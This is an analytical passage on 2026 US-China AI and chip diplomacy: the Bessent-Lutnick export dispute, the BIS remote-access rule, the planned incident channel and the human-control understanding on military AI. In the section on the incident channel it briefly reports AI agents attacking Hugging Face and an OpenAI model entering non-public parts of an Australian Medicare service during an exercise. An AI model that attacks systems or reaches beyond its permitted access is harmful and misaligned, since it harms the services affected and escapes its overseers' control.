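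Bessent did not deny the tension. On 13 November he told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, Greer's office and the State Department had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He did not mention that State, Defense and Energy also sit on the Commerce-led committee that decides on listings, or that the committee consults the Treasury when appropriate.

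If these reports are right, the minister in charge of export controls was protecting the trade relationship, while Bessent, the trade negotiator, wanted to risk it. This counts against the fear that his trade role would make him lenient on chip exports.

There are reasons for caution, though. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since both sought the Treasury post after the 2024 election. When Bessent spoke out, Lutnick was already in trouble because Huang had just admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the United States suspects of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Bessent was also asking for action against one company, a smaller step than restricting what China as a whole may buy.

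Trump described the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over chip exports as one between an adviser who wanted to be friendly with China and one who wanted "a blowup". He said he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. The newspaper also cites a Washington Post report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions and that Lutnick had resisted.

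### The November rule

On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips could rent time on them in another country's data centres. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. It also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

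Two days after Bessent told CNBC that Commerce was writing the rule, Commerce described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Agencies rarely credit their own rules to another department, and the wording may have been Commerce's way of passing responsibility to Bessent. He could no longer plausibly tell He Lifeng that chips were another department's responsibility. Lutnick still had power over how the rule would work, since it gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

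Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, so it does not appear to have come out of the AI talks. Beijing, however, connected it with the wider negotiations. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion, said it departed from the consensus between the two countries, and promised "necessary measures" in response.

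After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. If so, permission to buy the H200 had become a less valuable offer to Beijing. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes him as saying "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

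### Whether anyone traded safety for chips

No record shows an exchange of chip access for a promise on AI safety, and in the main policy change of the autumn, Washington tightened its controls while the AI talks continued. The lack of a record is only moderate evidence that no exchange took place, because Bessent had denied a link between chips and rare earths in June 2025 and acknowledged one a month later. Beijing would have welcomed his statement that no further restrictions were needed, but there is no evidence that he had promised it there or received anything for it.

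An unspoken exchange, in which Washington held back new restrictions to keep the AI talks going, would be harder to detect. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Their sources said Lutnick was reluctant to list companies because of the trade war, and the pause began before the two governments were reported to be considering AI talks.

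## What came of the talks by December 2026

Bessent's proposal on AI incidents became an agreement between the two presidents within a week. On 20 September he told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents.

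The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported on 24 September that Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. A line for sending warnings suited both presidents because Xi could present it as a safeguard and it did not delay any American models.

### The two official texts

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

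The Chinese government published its own list of results on 26 September, carried in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passage on AI matches the American one almost word for word, so the two sides probably negotiated it together. But it calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026", whereas the American wording, read strictly, would have allowed a meeting in October. The word "next" in both texts implies that the two governments counted an earlier meeting, presumably the one in New York, as the first exchange.

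The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little as long as both governments mean the same thing. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, so outsiders might wrongly think the American name excludes current models.

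The official wording is looser than Bessent's proposal. His term, notification mechanism, suggests that each government must tell the other when something goes wrong, while a communication channel only gives them a way to do so. The official wording also omits the reference to national security, which could widen the channel's scope or leave it undecided.

Xi's acceptance within five days suggests that Beijing was already close to agreeing in New York and had left the announcement to its president.

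Neither passage names the officials who will lead the dialogue, though Bessent still spoke for the American side in November. The Chinese list credits "the two economic and trade teams" with the results on tariffs and the Board of Trade, but its separate item on AI doesn't credit anyone.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly set limits on how far the dialogue could go, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China was more positive, and by 28 September it was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

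### What the incident channel still needs

Berkowitz writes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and the agreement that created it specified the circuits and terminals. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement that made clear to officers on duty what to report and how soon. The two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war.

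The AI channel has no public definition of an incident. In November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent described it as a way for either government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Each government would then be responsible for reporting on its own country's models.

This leaves much open, as two real cases show. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an American company's models, but they targeted another company, not the Chinese state. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington might owe Beijing a warning in both cases, because the same behaviour could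 recur against a Chinese system, or in neither, because China had suffered no harm.

Reporting is even harder for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospitals do. A rule that each government reports on models developed in its country works only if someone there can see how people are using them.

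If the threshold for a warning is low, each side will receive many warnings about minor faults and may stop taking them seriously. Each will also learn more about the other's weaknesses than the other would like. A high threshold, though, may mean that the warning comes only after the damage is done.

Someone must also be on duty to send and receive the alerts. The Treasury has no model evaluators, so an alert might have to pass through the NSA, CISA or CAISI before anyone understood it. In China, the internet regulator and the security services are better placed than He Lifeng's office to recognise an attack. Unless companies must report failures promptly, a government might not know to send an alert while a company is still investigating one.

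Even a well-equipped line is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need a rule requiring both sides to acknowledge messages, and preferably staff who deal with each other between emergencies.

An AI agent can move through several computer networks before investigators can establish who built it. Requiring notice within a few hours would produce warnings that later turned out to be wrong, but few warnings would be useful if the cause had to be confirmed first. One solution is to give early notice only that something has happened, followed by a fuller report. Bessent's remarks point to a prompt warning, but neither government has published a time limit.

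The two countries may find it hardest to agree on what happens after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes, which summarises his argument, also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

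A warning could calm such a situation only if the recipient believed it. A government that had deliberately attacked its rival could use the channel to blame a runaway model. The recipient would want logs or other evidence, but the sender would be reluctant to share anything that revealed how the model worked. The two sides could agree in advance on the minimum evidence an alert should include and whether the sender must shut the model down.

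On 17 November EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Neither the Chinese report of the presidents' meeting two days later nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions the channel. As far as outsiders could tell in early December, it was still an agreement in principle. The governments may have settled the details privately. They would have some reason to keep a precise threshold for incidents secret, since publishing it would show attackers what would go unreported, but that reason does not apply to naming the offices that run the channel.

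### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the promised exchange as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, they had not announced a date for one. No known report identifies a private session of specialists or who led it, but one might have taken place without being made public.

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November may have been the exchange. Lawder and Freifeld report that Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the new dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, who had led the September talks, were both in the room when Trump and Xi discussed AI.

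If that was all, it met the wording of the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views, but it would have made little progress on testing methods or a definition of an incident. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour, and the presidents also had to cover trade, farm purchases, Iran and Taiwan. Bessent took part as a member of Trump's delegation, not as the leader of a negotiation.

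### The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen

Some headlines after the summit said the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to the report, Trump said that he and Xi were both strongly interested in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimal safeguards, but had not discussed what those would be. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator that converts the sums in its report into yen, so its quotations may have been translated through Japanese and may differ from Trump's exact words.

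The agreement is therefore known only from one participant's description, which doesn't say what a guardrail would be. According to the same report, Trump said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. The two statements are compatible if "minimum" means something like the incident channel, but not if it means a rule that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

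Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention minimum guardrails. In it, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Xinhua used the American term in Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese word for AI in Xi's, so Beijing had not adopted the new name for its own use.

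Xinhua's English-language report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could well include AI.

### Humans and military decisions

Bessent was more definite the day after the summit, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

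Bessent's version covers far more than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima on human control of nuclear decisions. Only a few people in either country can order a nuclear strike, and they would do so very rarely, if ever. But armed forces constantly make other military decisions, such as choosing targets, steering drones, and defending ships against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to judge each one.

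It also requires less in each case. Controlling a decision includes being able to refuse it, whereas a person could be involved just by approving a plan and then leaving software to select the targets. During the interview, Bessent moved from "any" military decision to the principle that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that narrower wording, a general who orders an offensive has satisfied the agreement, however much of it is then automated.

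The United States would have to change little to comply. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 already called for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Neither country has said how it would verify the other's compliance. Verification would be difficult because a weapon that waits for a human order can look the same from outside as one that does not.

It is also unclear whether China regards this as an agreement. In 2024 both governments included the nuclear principle in their written accounts of the Lima meeting. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control fits what Bessent said, but it concerned AI in general, not armed forces, and Yang and Wang report it as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. The Chinese government had been cautious about broader commitments before, declining in September 2024 to endorse a non-binding declaration on military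 AI that about sixty countries supported in Seoul.

Xi may have accepted the principle in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound firmer than it was. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave his account in a television interview, although he was present at the meeting. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

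According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may do more than the AI channel to prevent a military accident. The memorandum is a separate item from the AI channel on the list, so the two governments would still have to decide which line to use if an AI system appeared to be attacking a military network.

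### The trade results

Bessent was also leading the trade negotiations, which had produced more formal arrangements than the AI talks but were just as unfinished. China's list of the September results included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way, which Bessent had suggested earlier. The United States would cut tariffs mostly on consumer goods, while China's cuts would include some farm commodities.

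CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun operating that week. China's commerce ministry said that the board first met on 13 November, by video, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of a "robust discussion" on trade but gave no specifics. Reuters expected the two presidents to take up the tariff cuts at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

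The future of the trade truce was also still to be settled at the Miami summit, since the truce would now expire on 10 January 2027, less than a month later. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

These dates put more pressure on the trade negotiators than anyone was putting on the AI dialogue. Importers will face higher tariffs if the truce lapses, and both presidents will have to explain why, but if nobody has defined an AI incident by January, the public may not notice until one occurs. The Board of Trade at least had a date for its first meeting, a farm group to follow and a list of goods to negotiate.

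The AI results were easier to keep, since neither country had to change a law or give up revenue for them. But trade disputes unrelated to AI could still disrupt the AI dialogue. It depended on the same senior officials, who would have less time for AI if they had to rescue the trade truce, and a new round of tariffs could make either government unwilling to share sensitive information.

### How analysts judged the results

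Most analysts thought the September summit was useful but modest. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the steps towards cooperation because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* (Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom, 2026) also described personal diplomacy rather than big breakthroughs, though it was about economic relations.

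George Chen, the Asia Group consultant, was among the more hopeful. After the New York meeting he told Sedensky that the agreement to keep talking was significant in itself, and that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Other governments could follow it more easily if they could see how it worked. By November Chen was more cautious, telling Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to "pick something relatively easy to start".

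The case for working groups is reasonable, but it depends on the groups meeting, and the Geneva talks of 2024 were held only once. By early December the Board of Trade had met, but the two governments' only known discussion of AI since September was at the presidents' summit. The hopeful view was therefore better supported for trade than for AI. An AI channel can still be worth having before its rules are complete, because it gives officials an agreed contact when they urgently need to reach the other side.

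Other analysts doubted that the friendlier relationship would last. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that they saw AI as a danger to both countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation. After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

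Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing blamed divisions within the Trump administration for the latest curbs. She told China Money Network that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team before the Miami summit. Bessent would once have been an obvious person for them to approach, but his department, the Treasury, had helped draft the curbs.
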